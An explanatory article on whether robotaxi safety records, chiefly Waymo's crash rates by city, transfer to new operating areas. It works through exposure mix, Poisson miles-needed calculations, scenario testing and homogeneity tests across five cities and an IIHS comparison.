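# Whether safety evidence from one operating area transfers to a new one

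## What does it mean for safety evidence to transfer to a new operating area?

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that drives a vehicle with no human at the controls. Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs such vehicles as taxis in American cities and publishes its mileage and crash counts. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, 92.1 million of them in Phoenix, according to Waymo's public safety data. Such evidence always comes from particular places, so when a company wants to open somewhere else, such as a city with denser traffic or snow, regulators, insurers and riders have to decide how much weight to give it.

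On September 1, 2026, Waymo began carrying the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Fox Business, 2026) reports that at the launch the company cited 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers have over the same distance. Waymo's published record comes from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Unlike those areas, Denver gets appreciable snow, as does Detroit, where Waymo started fully autonomous tests in October (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). Waymo also tested in Denver before the launch. *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) describes test cars on the city's streets from September 2025, some with an employee in the driver's seat and some empty.

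The source area is where the evidence comes from, and the target area is the new one. Evidence transfers to the degree that it justifies a claim about the target area before the fleet has driven much there.

### Conditions, miles and crashes

A developer builds a system for a stated set of conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, uses a definition from the engineering society SAE. Under that definition, the conditions can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. For example, an ODD might include light rain, below 2.5 millimeters an hour, but nothing heavier.

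A system's target operational domain (TOD) is the set of conditions it actually meets in a deployment. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the UK Department for Transport, describes the ODD as the design intent and the TOD as the deployment reality. The light-rain example comes from a draft standard on describing ODDs by ISO (2022), the international standards body. ISO also warns there that no practical ODD will cover everything in a TOD, so it asks for an objective boundary between the two and for fallback maneuvers when a vehicle crosses it. To be usable for crash rates, a TOD has to include how often each condition occurs, because a city with one icy week a year would have the same list of conditions as a city with three icy months.

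Exposure is the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened, usually measured in miles. Rider-only miles are driven with no human driver in the vehicle, so nobody could take the wheel to prevent a crash. Dividing crashes by millions of miles gives incidents per million miles (IPMM), so 7 crashes in 10 million miles is 0.7 IPMM. Only a few operators release their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the types of crash that automated and human-driven vehicles have, but that comparison cannot show which vehicles crash more often.

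What counts as a crash also varies:

| Outcome | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Police-reported | Any crash for which the police filed a report |
| Any injury | A crash that hurt anyone involved, however slightly |
| Airbag | A crash in which an airbag fired, in any vehicle or in the automated vehicle only |
| Serious injury or worse | A crash in which the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death |
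| Fatal | A crash that killed someone |

These categories overlap, and an airbag can fire in a crash that hurts nobody. Serious injuries and deaths share a category because, as Waymo explains, a system whose few bad crashes were all fatal would look excellent on a count of serious injuries alone. The outcomes differ greatly in frequency. Waymo's rate over all its areas is 0.67 IPMM for any injury and 0.01 for serious injury or worse, and the company gives no separate fatal rate because it has not yet driven enough miles for a significant comparison. A claim that safety evidence transfers therefore needs to specify which outcome it covers. Evidence that minor injuries are as rare in the new city as in the old one would leave the new city's death rate mostly uncertain.

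The human benchmark is the estimated crash rate of human drivers in the same area. Waymo computes it from police-reported crashes and traffic mileage in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and weights the result toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. The rate ratio is the system's crash rate divided by this benchmark, so a ratio of 0.18 means a crash rate 82% lower than the benchmark.

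Dividing by miles solves only part of the problem. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the comparison still depends on operating conditions, geography, the ODD and how the analyst built the benchmark.

### An area's crash rate as a sum over conditions

Suppose an analyst sorts a fleet's miles into conditions that do not overlap and that together cover all the driving: quiet streets by day, dense streets at night, and so on. The crashes in each condition equal the miles in that condition times the crash rate in it. Adding these up and dividing by total miles gives

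**area's crash rate = sum over conditions of (share of miles in the condition × crash rate in the condition)**

The shares are called the exposure mix, and the rates within conditions are called the conditional rates. This identity holds regardless of the car or city.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates the same sum with a program that recognizes 95% of cat pictures and 85% of dog pictures. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about 3 to 4, the accuracy is 90.7%. Neither tester made a mistake, and the results for the same program differ only because the mix of pictures differs. Wiesbrock concludes that a description of an ODD must include the probabilities of its conditions before anyone can use it to interpret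 test results.

In a hypothetical driving example, 80% of the source city's miles are on quiet streets by day, with 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, and 20% are on dense streets at night, with 1.5. The city's overall rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7 injury crashes per million miles.

Now write *p* for a condition's share of miles in the source area and *q* for its share in the target area, and *a* and *b* for the conditional rates in source and target. The gap between the two cities' rates splits into three sums:

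**target rate − source rate = Σ (q − p) × a + Σ q × (b − a) + Σ(new) q × b**

The first two sums cover conditions the source fleet has driven in, and the last covers those it has never driven in. Any one of the three can make transfer fail on its own. They can also cancel each other out, so two cities with equal overall rates may still differ in every condition.

### Three ways for transfer to fail

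**The exposure mix changes.** The target city might have the same two kinds of street, but with 40% of miles on quiet streets by day and 60% on dense streets at night. The system's rate on each kind of street stays the same, but its overall rate rises from 0.7 to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.1 IPMM. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It is a realistic worry, since Waymo notes that human crash rates are generally higher in denser parts of a city and late at night. It is also the easiest of the three failures to handle, because the source record already contains the rate for each kind of street, and an analyst who knows the new mix can reweight them.

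**The conditional rates change.** Two places can fit the same description and still differ in ways that affect the system. Dense streets at night in the target city might have steeper hills, more double-parked trucks, or more drivers who run red lights. If the rate on those streets is 2.0 instead of 1.5, the target city's rate becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.4 IPMM. That is twice the source rate, while reweighting would have predicted 1.1.

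Part of the difficulty is that a driving system receives pixels rather than the descriptions people write of operating conditions. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the distribution of conditions as engineers describe them, such as weather and road features, from the distribution of pixels that reaches the system. An unfamiliar style of traffic signal could change the pixels without changing the description. An analyst can split conditions more finely, so that "dense streets at night" becomes "dense, steep streets at night with parked trucks". Some changes in the rate within a condition then become changes in the mix of conditions. But every split leaves fewer miles in each condition, and a sufficiently detailed description would apply to only one street.

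HORIBA MIRA's report would tie the TOD to a named route or mapped area. It would not let a developer test only in Greenwich and Coventry and then win approval for a route in Milton Keynes, because the world contains too many permutations of road. This is a good argument for requiring some local testing, but it doesn't show that the earlier driving is worthless or how much local testing should be enough.

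**The target area has conditions that the source area never had.** A safety record from Phoenix, for example, includes no driving on snow. Suppose 5% of miles in the target city are on snow and the rest keep the source city's rate of 0.7 IPMM. The target city's overall rate would be 0.77 if the rate on snow were 2, and 1.67 if it were 20. An analyst can't tell which is right from dry miles, however many there are, unless something else connects driving on dry roads to driving on snow.

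Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) asserts such a connection, presenting a single system for foggy San Francisco and snowy Denver. It cites tens of thousands of miles in snow, more than 100 million autonomous miles overall, and supporting closed-course tests and simulation. The snow miles are useful for training, but there are far too few to measure crash rates well. Even a fleet with 7 injury crashes per million miles, ten times the rate in the invented source city, would more likely than not cover 90,000 miles without an injury crash.

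An operator can partly control its exposure mix by keeping the fleet parked in some conditions. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on November 18, 2026 in heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). It announced another pause from November 23, ahead of more storms, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported. The San Francisco record therefore leaves out those storms, and applying it to San Francisco in all weather is already extrapolation, even though the city is the same. The same policy in Denver would keep the share of snowy miles near zero, but only if the cars could avoid being caught in a storm mid-trip. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* makes the general point that developers can use the ODD to narrow what they have to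 prove, but they then have to ensure that the vehicle stays within it.

Evidence from several source cities is better than evidence from one because a new area's conditions may be a mixture of theirs. *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization* (2024) considers target areas whose conditions are a weighted mixture of those in the source areas, for instance 30% like Phoenix and 70% like San Francisco. If the crash rate under each condition is the same everywhere, the target's overall crash rate is the same weighted average of the source cities' rates, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. This doesn't apply to a snowy city if none of the source cities has snow, because no mixture of their conditions includes snow.

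A safety record reflects the driving system as well as the place where it drove. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, and the September launches brought a newer vehicle and a newer version of the driving system to the public.

### Which claim is supposed to transfer

People who say that a system's safety record carries over to a new city may mean different things. They may expect about the same crash rate there, or about the same ratio between the system's crash rate and that of local human drivers. A regulator with a fixed threshold may care only whether the system will also meet that threshold in the new city.

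In the earlier example, the system's rate in the source city was 0.7 IPMM. Suppose the human benchmark there is 2.8 IPMM, and human drivers crash twice as often in the target city. The table shows two possible outcomes in the target city, with a threshold of 1.0 IPMM.

| | Source city | Target city, if the absolute rate holds | Target city, if the rate ratio holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's crash rate | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
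| Human benchmark | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Rate ratio | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Threshold of 1.0 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

When the absolute rate stays the same, the ratio halves and the system looks twice as good relative to humans, although its driving is no better. The ratio can also rise. In a quiet suburb with a human benchmark of 0.7, a system that kept its rate of 0.7 would be no better than human drivers. Differences this large are realistic, since Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

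If the system has the same advantage over humans in every condition, the rate ratio doesn't depend on the mix of conditions. It should then transfer better than the absolute rate, because a harder city raises the crash rates of humans and the system in the same proportion. The overall ratio is an average of the ratios within conditions, weighted by the number of human crashes in each. If those ratios differ, the overall ratio changes with the mix, even when no driver, human or automated, drives any differently.

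Waymo's safety performance relative to human drivers appears to differ a good deal by type of crash. Over all its areas, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the human benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 predicted. For both types together, the ratio of actual to predicted crashes is 103 to 573, or 0.18. In a city where human drivers had equal numbers of both types, the same performance on each would give a ratio of 0.28.

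The ratio can also change because of differences in crash reporting. Waymo acknowledges evidence that the share of crashes missing from police records varies from place to place, but its correction for injury crashes uses one national estimate. If drivers in a city report a smaller share of their crashes than average, the benchmark there will be too low and the system will look worse than it is.

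The fixed threshold avoids the benchmark but ignores how dangerous the local roads already are. HORIBA MIRA's report recommends against a universal numerical threshold and instead recommends a case for each system and each deployment. Waymo likewise decides whether a system is "safe enough" before release, separately from its crash comparisons. It makes that decision with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, and later uses the crash record to check the process.

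Still, transferring a pass requires less precision than transferring a crash rate. A system at 0.7 IPMM fails a threshold of 1.0 if its rate rises by more than 43%, and in the invented target city the change of mix alone raised it by more than that. A system at 0.1 could have a rate nine times as high in the new city and still pass, so an analyst could misjudge that rate badly and still be right that the system passes.

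## How many miles must be driven in a new city if its record has to stand alone?

The most cautious way to judge a fleet's safety in a new city is to count only its crashes there. The number of miles this requires depends on how rare the crashes are and how far the system's true crash rate is below the rate it has to beat. A couple of million miles can be enough to judge the rate of injuries of any severity, but judging the rate of deaths takes hundreds of millions.

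### The zero-event rule

Analysts usually model crash counts with the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen one at a time, independently of each other and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ crashes per million miles and the fleet drives *m* million miles, the expected number of crashes is λ*m*, and

**probability of exactly *k* crashes = e^(−λm) × (λm)^k / k!**

For *k* = 0 this reduces to e^(−λm). A fleet that averages one crash per million miles therefore has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one, and a 5% chance of driving three million. To turn this into a test, take λ to be the rate that the fleet has to beat, and require enough crash-free miles that a fleet with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of completing them:

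**e^(−λm) ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ**

The same formula appears in ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise without a vehicle malfunction. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) shows how the standard uses it to set a test distance for automatic emergency braking. Some analysts instead treat each mile or kilometer as a separate trial, which makes a negligible difference according to *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021). Requiring 99% confidence has a larger effect, raising the factor from 3.0 to 4.6.

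Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" means a fleet with a worse failure rate than the stated one would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure. It doesn't mean that the fleet is 95% likely to be safe enough, because that probability also depends on how likely the fleet was to be safe before the driving started.

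### Why RAND's answer ran to billions of miles

The best-known application of these formulas is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, an American research organization. By 2015 Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, two with injuries and none fatal. That was too little driving to compare their injury or death rates with those of humans. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much would be enough. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the zero-event rule gives 2.996 / 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, the same fleet would need 3.9 million miles, or two months.

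These are minimum distances because they assume that nothing goes wrong. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet 20% safer would have only a 9% chance. Detecting a modest improvement therefore requires continuing the test until there have been enough deaths to tell two similar rates apart.

Over 5 billion miles, for example, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and a system with a 20% lower rate would cause about 43. But the system's count would vary by chance, and because it is a Poisson count, its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 6.6. The gap of 11 deaths is about 1.65 standard deviations, so the system would pass a test at the 5% level half the time. This chance of detecting a real difference is the test's power. Kalra and Paddock found that 80% power would take about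 11 billion miles, or five centuries for their fleet of 100 cars.

Under their approximation, the miles needed to show an improvement of *A* are proportional to (1 − *A*) / *A*². Halving the improvement therefore more than quadruples the miles, and showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion. Large improvements take far fewer miles to show. If a system's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of passing a test that allows up to two deaths.

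RAND's fleet is also small by today's standards. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025. Six months later, the total had reached 271.3 million. At that pace, Waymo drives 275 million miles in about 16 months, but only across all its cities combined. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test-driving alone can't provide sufficient evidence still holds for deaths in a single new city.

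### A ladder of severity for Austin

Less serious outcomes require far fewer miles. The table applies the Poisson model to Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers in Austin. The last row uses RAND's national death rate because Waymo's safety page gives no fatal-crash benchmark for the city.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no events | Miles needed with at most two |
|---|---|---|---|
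| Any injury | 3.25 | 0.9 million | 1.9 million |
| Airbag, any vehicle | 2.32 | 1.3 million | 2.7 million |
| Airbag, automated vehicle | 1.95 | 1.5 million | 3.2 million |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.17 | 18 million | 37 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million | 580 million |

A longer test can be better than the shortest one. A system with one fifth of the human rate would fail the no-event test 45% of the time through bad luck, whichever row of the table is used. If the test allows two events, the system has to drive about twice as far but would fail only 13% of the time.

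Suppose a new fleet in Austin drives 2 million miles, and its true rate of injury crashes is 0.67 per million miles, the average over all of Waymo's areas. Human drivers would average 6.5 injury crashes over that distance. The chance that they would have two or fewer is 4.3%, and the chance of three or fewer is 11%, so the fleet can have at most two if it is to show, at the 5% level, that its crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. The fleet would average 1.3 crashes and would pass this test about 85% of the time.

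Passing such a test reveals much less about the fleet's actual crash rate. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, an analyst needs about 96 crashes to estimate a rate to within 20%, whatever their severity. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that takes 143 million miles, more than Waymo has driven in any one city. Its published rate in Austin is 0.52, based on 11 crashes in 21.1 million miles, with a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.93. The whole interval is far below the human rate of 3.25, but its upper end is more than three times its lower end.

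### No serious crashes in Atlanta and Austin

Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries or worse in either Atlanta or Austin and gives the difference from human drivers as −100% in both cities, but the two results are not equally strong evidence of safety.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's fleet in Atlanta had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious crash. At the benchmark rate of 0.22 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had none about 15% of the time (e^(−1.9) ≈ 0.15). By the usual 95% standard, this is not yet evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes there than human drivers do. By the same standard, the record is even compatible with a rate 58% above the human one. About 5 million more miles without a serious crash would be enough to meet the standard.

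The fleet had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin. At the human benchmark of 0.17 crashes per million miles, the expected number of crashes is 3.6, and the chance of having none is about 3%. This narrowly passes the zero-event rule, which is one-sided and requires 3.0 expected crashes. An ordinary two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, which raises the requirement to 3.7, slightly more than Austin's 3.6.

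Injury crashes in Atlanta give indirect evidence about the rate of serious ones. Waymo's cars had about 7 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 56. Even allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to be above 1.5 per million miles. Among human drivers in Atlanta, about 3% of injury crashes are serious. If the share for Waymo's cars is no higher, their rate of serious crashes is at most about 0.05 per million miles, a quarter of the benchmark. Betschinske and colleagues describe this technique, which splits a rare event into a frequent one and the probability that it leads to the rare one. That probability has to be justified, which is the technique's weakness. Atlanta has no serious crashes to examine, so the justification would have to come from elsewhere, and the city's record would no longer stand alone.

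### Whether the Poisson assumptions hold

Crash rates vary with the hour and the weather, but that variation alone does not invalidate the test. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, use a model in which the rate changes over time. The total count still follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean equal to the rate added up over the period. The test does require the mix of driving conditions to match those the fleet will face afterward.

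The zero-event rule assumes that crashes are independent, but a software fault shared by the whole fleet or a sudden storm could cause several together. If crashes always came in pairs, the same number of crashes would come from half as many separate events, and the rule would require twice the miles. Atlanta's 15% would become 39%. Real clustering is presumably much milder, but Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two of its own cars counts twice.

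The 5% error rate applies only if the analyst fixes the test's length in advance. Suppose a fleet in Austin has an injury crash before reaching 0.9 million miles, and its operator extends the test to 1.5 million miles with one crash allowed, then, after a second crash, to 1.9 million with two allowed. Each test on its own has a 5% error rate, but a fleet no better than human drivers would pass one of the three about 9% of the time. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test of this kind.

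Analysts can recheck public crash records with every update, so a test designed for a single look at the data is a poor fit. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reviews methods whose error guarantees hold however often anyone checks the data, and explains them through betting. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the fleet crashes at the human rate, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the analyst can reject the claim as soon as the gambler reaches that amount.

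This freedom requires more miles. With one natural setting of Lindon and Kallus's method, a fleet without crashes has to drive until human drivers would be expected to have had 4.7 crashes, rather than 3.0. For injury crashes in Austin, that raises the minimum from 0.9 million to 1.5 million miles. Austin's record on serious injuries wouldn't pass, because only 3.6 would be expected from human drivers.

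Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider a constant failure rate plausible for a finished vehicle in an unchanging environment. They suggest it might also be a fair approximation while the learned software is still changing, if a simpler safety system, such as one that stops the car, keeps the overall failure rate low and steady. A major update or a move to another country would invalidate the assumption.

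Restarting the count after each update is less strict than it sounds, because it gives the fleet unlimited attempts. If a fleet no safer than human drivers made a cosmetic change and restarted the count after every injury crash, it would reach the required 0.9 million miles without one in Austin after driving about 5.8 million miles on average. Pooling the miles from all releases avoids this problem, but years of good driving can then hide a recent decline in safety.

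The calculations so far treat the human rate as exact. Waymo shows that random error in that rate hardly matters once the human record exceeds 100 million miles, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller fleet. But adding human miles doesn't remove bias. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury benchmark for Austin would be 2.2 rather than 3.25, and the minimum would rise from 0.9 to 1.4 million miles. The human rate also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the national death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

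Another objection is that people always know more about a car than its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by one of the 2020 study's authors, argues that any developer would take precautions that support some confidence in a vehicle before it drives, and that the better question is how much confidence the driving adds. But it also criticizes claims of great safety that rest on far too little evidence.

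### Testing scenarios instead of driving miles

Developers usually choose dangerous situations in advance, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and stage them in simulation or on a test track. This scenario-based testing could shorten testing in a new city if it finds the system's faults faster than ordinary driving does.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares mile-based testing with scenario-based testing. It models driving as a random sequence of scenarios and assumes the system has a single fault, which is removed as soon as a tester finds it. Mile-based testing draws scenarios as often as they occur on the road, while scenario-based testing sorts them into categories and runs the same number of tests in each. If the fault is confined to one category, scenario-based testing does better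 than mile-based testing when that category is rarer on the road than in the test plan, and worse when it is more common on the road.

Suppose there are 100 categories and 10,000 tests, and a fault shows up in 1% of the scenarios in one category. Scenario-based testing runs 100 tests in that category and has a 63% chance of finding the fault. If the category makes up 0.1% of real driving, mile-based testing reaches it about 10 times and has about a 10% chance of finding the fault. If the category makes up 5%, mile-based testing reaches it 500 times and almost certainly finds the fault. Mile-based testing is therefore better at finding the faults that cause most harm because they come up often, but it is more likely than scenario-based testing to miss faults in rare situations.

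The number of faults found is also a poor guide to safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Fixing many such faults could leave the crash rate almost unchanged.

Scenario tests also do not yield a crash rate by themselves, because the analyst still has to weight each category of scenario by how often it occurs in the new city. A simulator that reproduces natural traffic can supply those weights. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles for the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, after about 6,000 simulated runs. That was about 2,000 times the human rate, so crashes were frequent enough to estimate from that many runs. The test also gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, which real sensors would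 not.

Simulated results are useful for a safety claim only if they match results on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose checking this by running comparable simulated and road scenarios. In their illustration, a system has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%. After some improvements to the simulator, its rate matches the road rate to within an allowance of 2 percentage points. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and, after adding the allowance, conclude with 90% confidence that the true near-miss rate is between 0.7% and 5.0%.

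The 500 road scenarios alone would have given a narrower 90% interval, about 2.1% to 4.7%. More simulation can't fix this, because most of the wider interval's width comes from the allowance. Reducing the allowance to half a percentage point would take at least 5,000 road scenarios, even with a perfect simulator.

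## Has robotaxi safety been consistent from city to city?

Waymo's cars have had injury crashes at similar rates in the five areas for which it publishes comparisons. Their advantage over local human drivers has varied more, from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco, but much of that variation depends on how analysts measure human driving. Five areas that Waymo chose are also weak evidence about other kinds of city.

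### Waymo's record in five areas

Waymo's latest published figures, as of late November 2026, run through the end of June. In the table, crash rates are in incidents per million miles (IPMM), the human rates are Waymo's benchmarks, and the airbag columns cover crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

| Area | Rider-only miles | Injury, Waymo | Injury, human | Rate ratio | Airbag, Waymo | Airbag, human | Rate ratio |
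|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1.32 | 0.23 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.93 | 0.16 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 2.32 | 0.10 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 2.77 | 0.08 |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.18 |

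Waymo's injury rate in the city where it is highest is 1.7 times its rate in the city where it is lowest. The human benchmarks differ between cities by a factor of up to 3.4, and the ratios of Waymo's rate to the benchmark differ by a factor of up to 3.5. Waymo's cars have had only three crashes with serious injuries, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, which is too few to compare cities.

In Waymo's data through December 2025, the reduction in injury crashes was 90% in San Francisco, 80% in Austin, 71% in Phoenix and 64% in Los Angeles. These cities ranked in the same order in Waymo's next release, which added Atlanta (Waymo, 2026). The releases are not independent because each includes all the earlier miles, but more than a third of the miles in the latest one are from 2026.

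### Could chance explain the differences?

Even if the true injury rate were the same everywhere, crash counts would vary by chance. A homogeneity test checks whether they vary by more than that. An analyst can recover the counts for the test by multiplying each city's rate by its miles and rounding to a whole number. They total 183 injury crashes. The benchmarks imply 1,024 for human drivers over the same miles, and the difference of 841 matches the one Waymo reports.

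If Waymo's cars had the same crash rate in all five areas, the best estimate of that rate would be 183 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, or 0.674 IPMM. Over the 92.1 million Phoenix miles, they should then have had 0.674 × 92.1 = 62 injury crashes. If instead the ratio of their crash rate to that of human drivers was the same everywhere, the best estimate of it would be 183 / 1,024 = 0.179, where 1,024 is the number of injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles in all five areas. Human drivers would have had about 180 of those in Phoenix, so Waymo's cars should have had about 32 there.

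| Area | Actual injury crashes | Expected with one crash rate | Expected with one rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 52 | 62.1 | 32.1 |
| San Francisco | 55 | 55.6 | 98.9 |
| Los Angeles | 58 | 45.3 | 29.9 |
| Austin | 11 | 14.2 | 12.2 |
| Atlanta | 7 | 5.8 | 9.9 |
| Chi-square | | 6.2 | 59.3 |

The chi-square statistic in the last row is the sum over the five areas of

**(actual − expected)² / expected**

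With five areas and one quantity estimated from the data, the statistic has four degrees of freedom. If the hypothesis is true, it exceeds 9.5 5% of the time. A single crash rate fits the data, because a value of 6.2 or more would come up 18% of the time. A single rate ratio does not fit, at least with Waymo's benchmarks, because a value of 59.3 or more would come up less than once in a hundred billion times.

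A good fit doesn't prove that the rates are equal. The rate in Los Angeles is 53% higher than in Phoenix, and the difference would be significant at the 5% level in a test of those two cities alone, though this is weaker evidence because the pair was picked for looking different. After allowing for chance, the five crash rates have an estimated standard deviation of about 13% of their average, compared with about 70% for the rate ratios. Five cities are too few to estimate these spreads precisely. If the true spread in crash rates were 30%, a statistic as low as 6.2 would still occur roughly one time in five.

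Airbag crashes show a weaker contrast. There were 28 in Phoenix, 26 in San Francisco, 19 in Los Angeles, 5 in Austin and 2 in Atlanta. The statistic is 0.5 for a single crash rate and 5.8 for a single rate ratio, so the data fit both hypotheses. The two are harder to tell apart here because there are fewer of these crashes and the human benchmark varies less between cities. Only the injury-crash data clearly show that the system's own rate is steadier than its advantage over local humans.

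Airbag counts do avoid one problem with injury counts. An empty car has no one in it to injure, but the airbags in Waymo's cars fire whether or not anyone is aboard. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* attributes about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between automated and human crashes to the lack of people in empty cars. If Waymo's cars drive empty more often in one city than in another, their injury rates could differ even if they drive equally well. Los Angeles has the highest injury rate of the five, yet no crash there fired the Waymo car's own airbag or caused a serious injury, so its extra crashes seem to be mild.

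The mix of crash types may explain why the injury rate is so steady. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, analyzed 56.7 million miles through January 2025. They found that Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers (95% interval: 87% to 99%), and did not do significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types studied. The reduction at intersections is still 96% in the latest data, although Phoenix's share of the miles has fallen from more than half to about a third.

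With those crashes nearly gone, front-to-rear collisions make up 88 of the 183 that remain. In most of these, another driver probably ran into the Waymo car, and that risk may not depend much on how difficult a city is to drive in. This explanation is a conjecture, but researchers could test it with the crash types Waymo publishes for each city.

### An independent count by insurers' researchers

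The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, has made its own comparison using a different outcome and benchmark. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that companies had to file with the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024. They had 977 incidents after removing duplicates, and 736 after also excluding those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, and two that had no usable description.

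Most of these were contacts so minor that a human driver would not have reported them to the police. The researchers therefore read every description and, ignoring damage to expensive sensors, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They counted 159 crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

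Teoh and colleagues gave no intervals for individual cities. Those below come from the Poisson model and treat the human rates as exact.

| Area | Waymo's miles | Crashes | Waymo IPMM | Human IPMM | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
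| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | −87% to +274% |

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that the Austin sample was small. Waymo's cars had two crashes there, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance, so the result is not evidence that either crashes less often. Waymo's latest data for Austin cover 38 times as many miles.

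With Austin left out, the homogeneity test again rejects a single rate ratio for all the cities but not a single crash rate. The statistic is 15.6 for the rate ratio and 1.8 for the crash rate, and the 5% limit is 6.0 on two degrees of freedom. Waymo's own crash rate again varied less from city to city than its advantage over humans did. But the cities rank differently, since San Francisco has the largest advantage in Waymo's table and the smallest of these three in the IIHS study.

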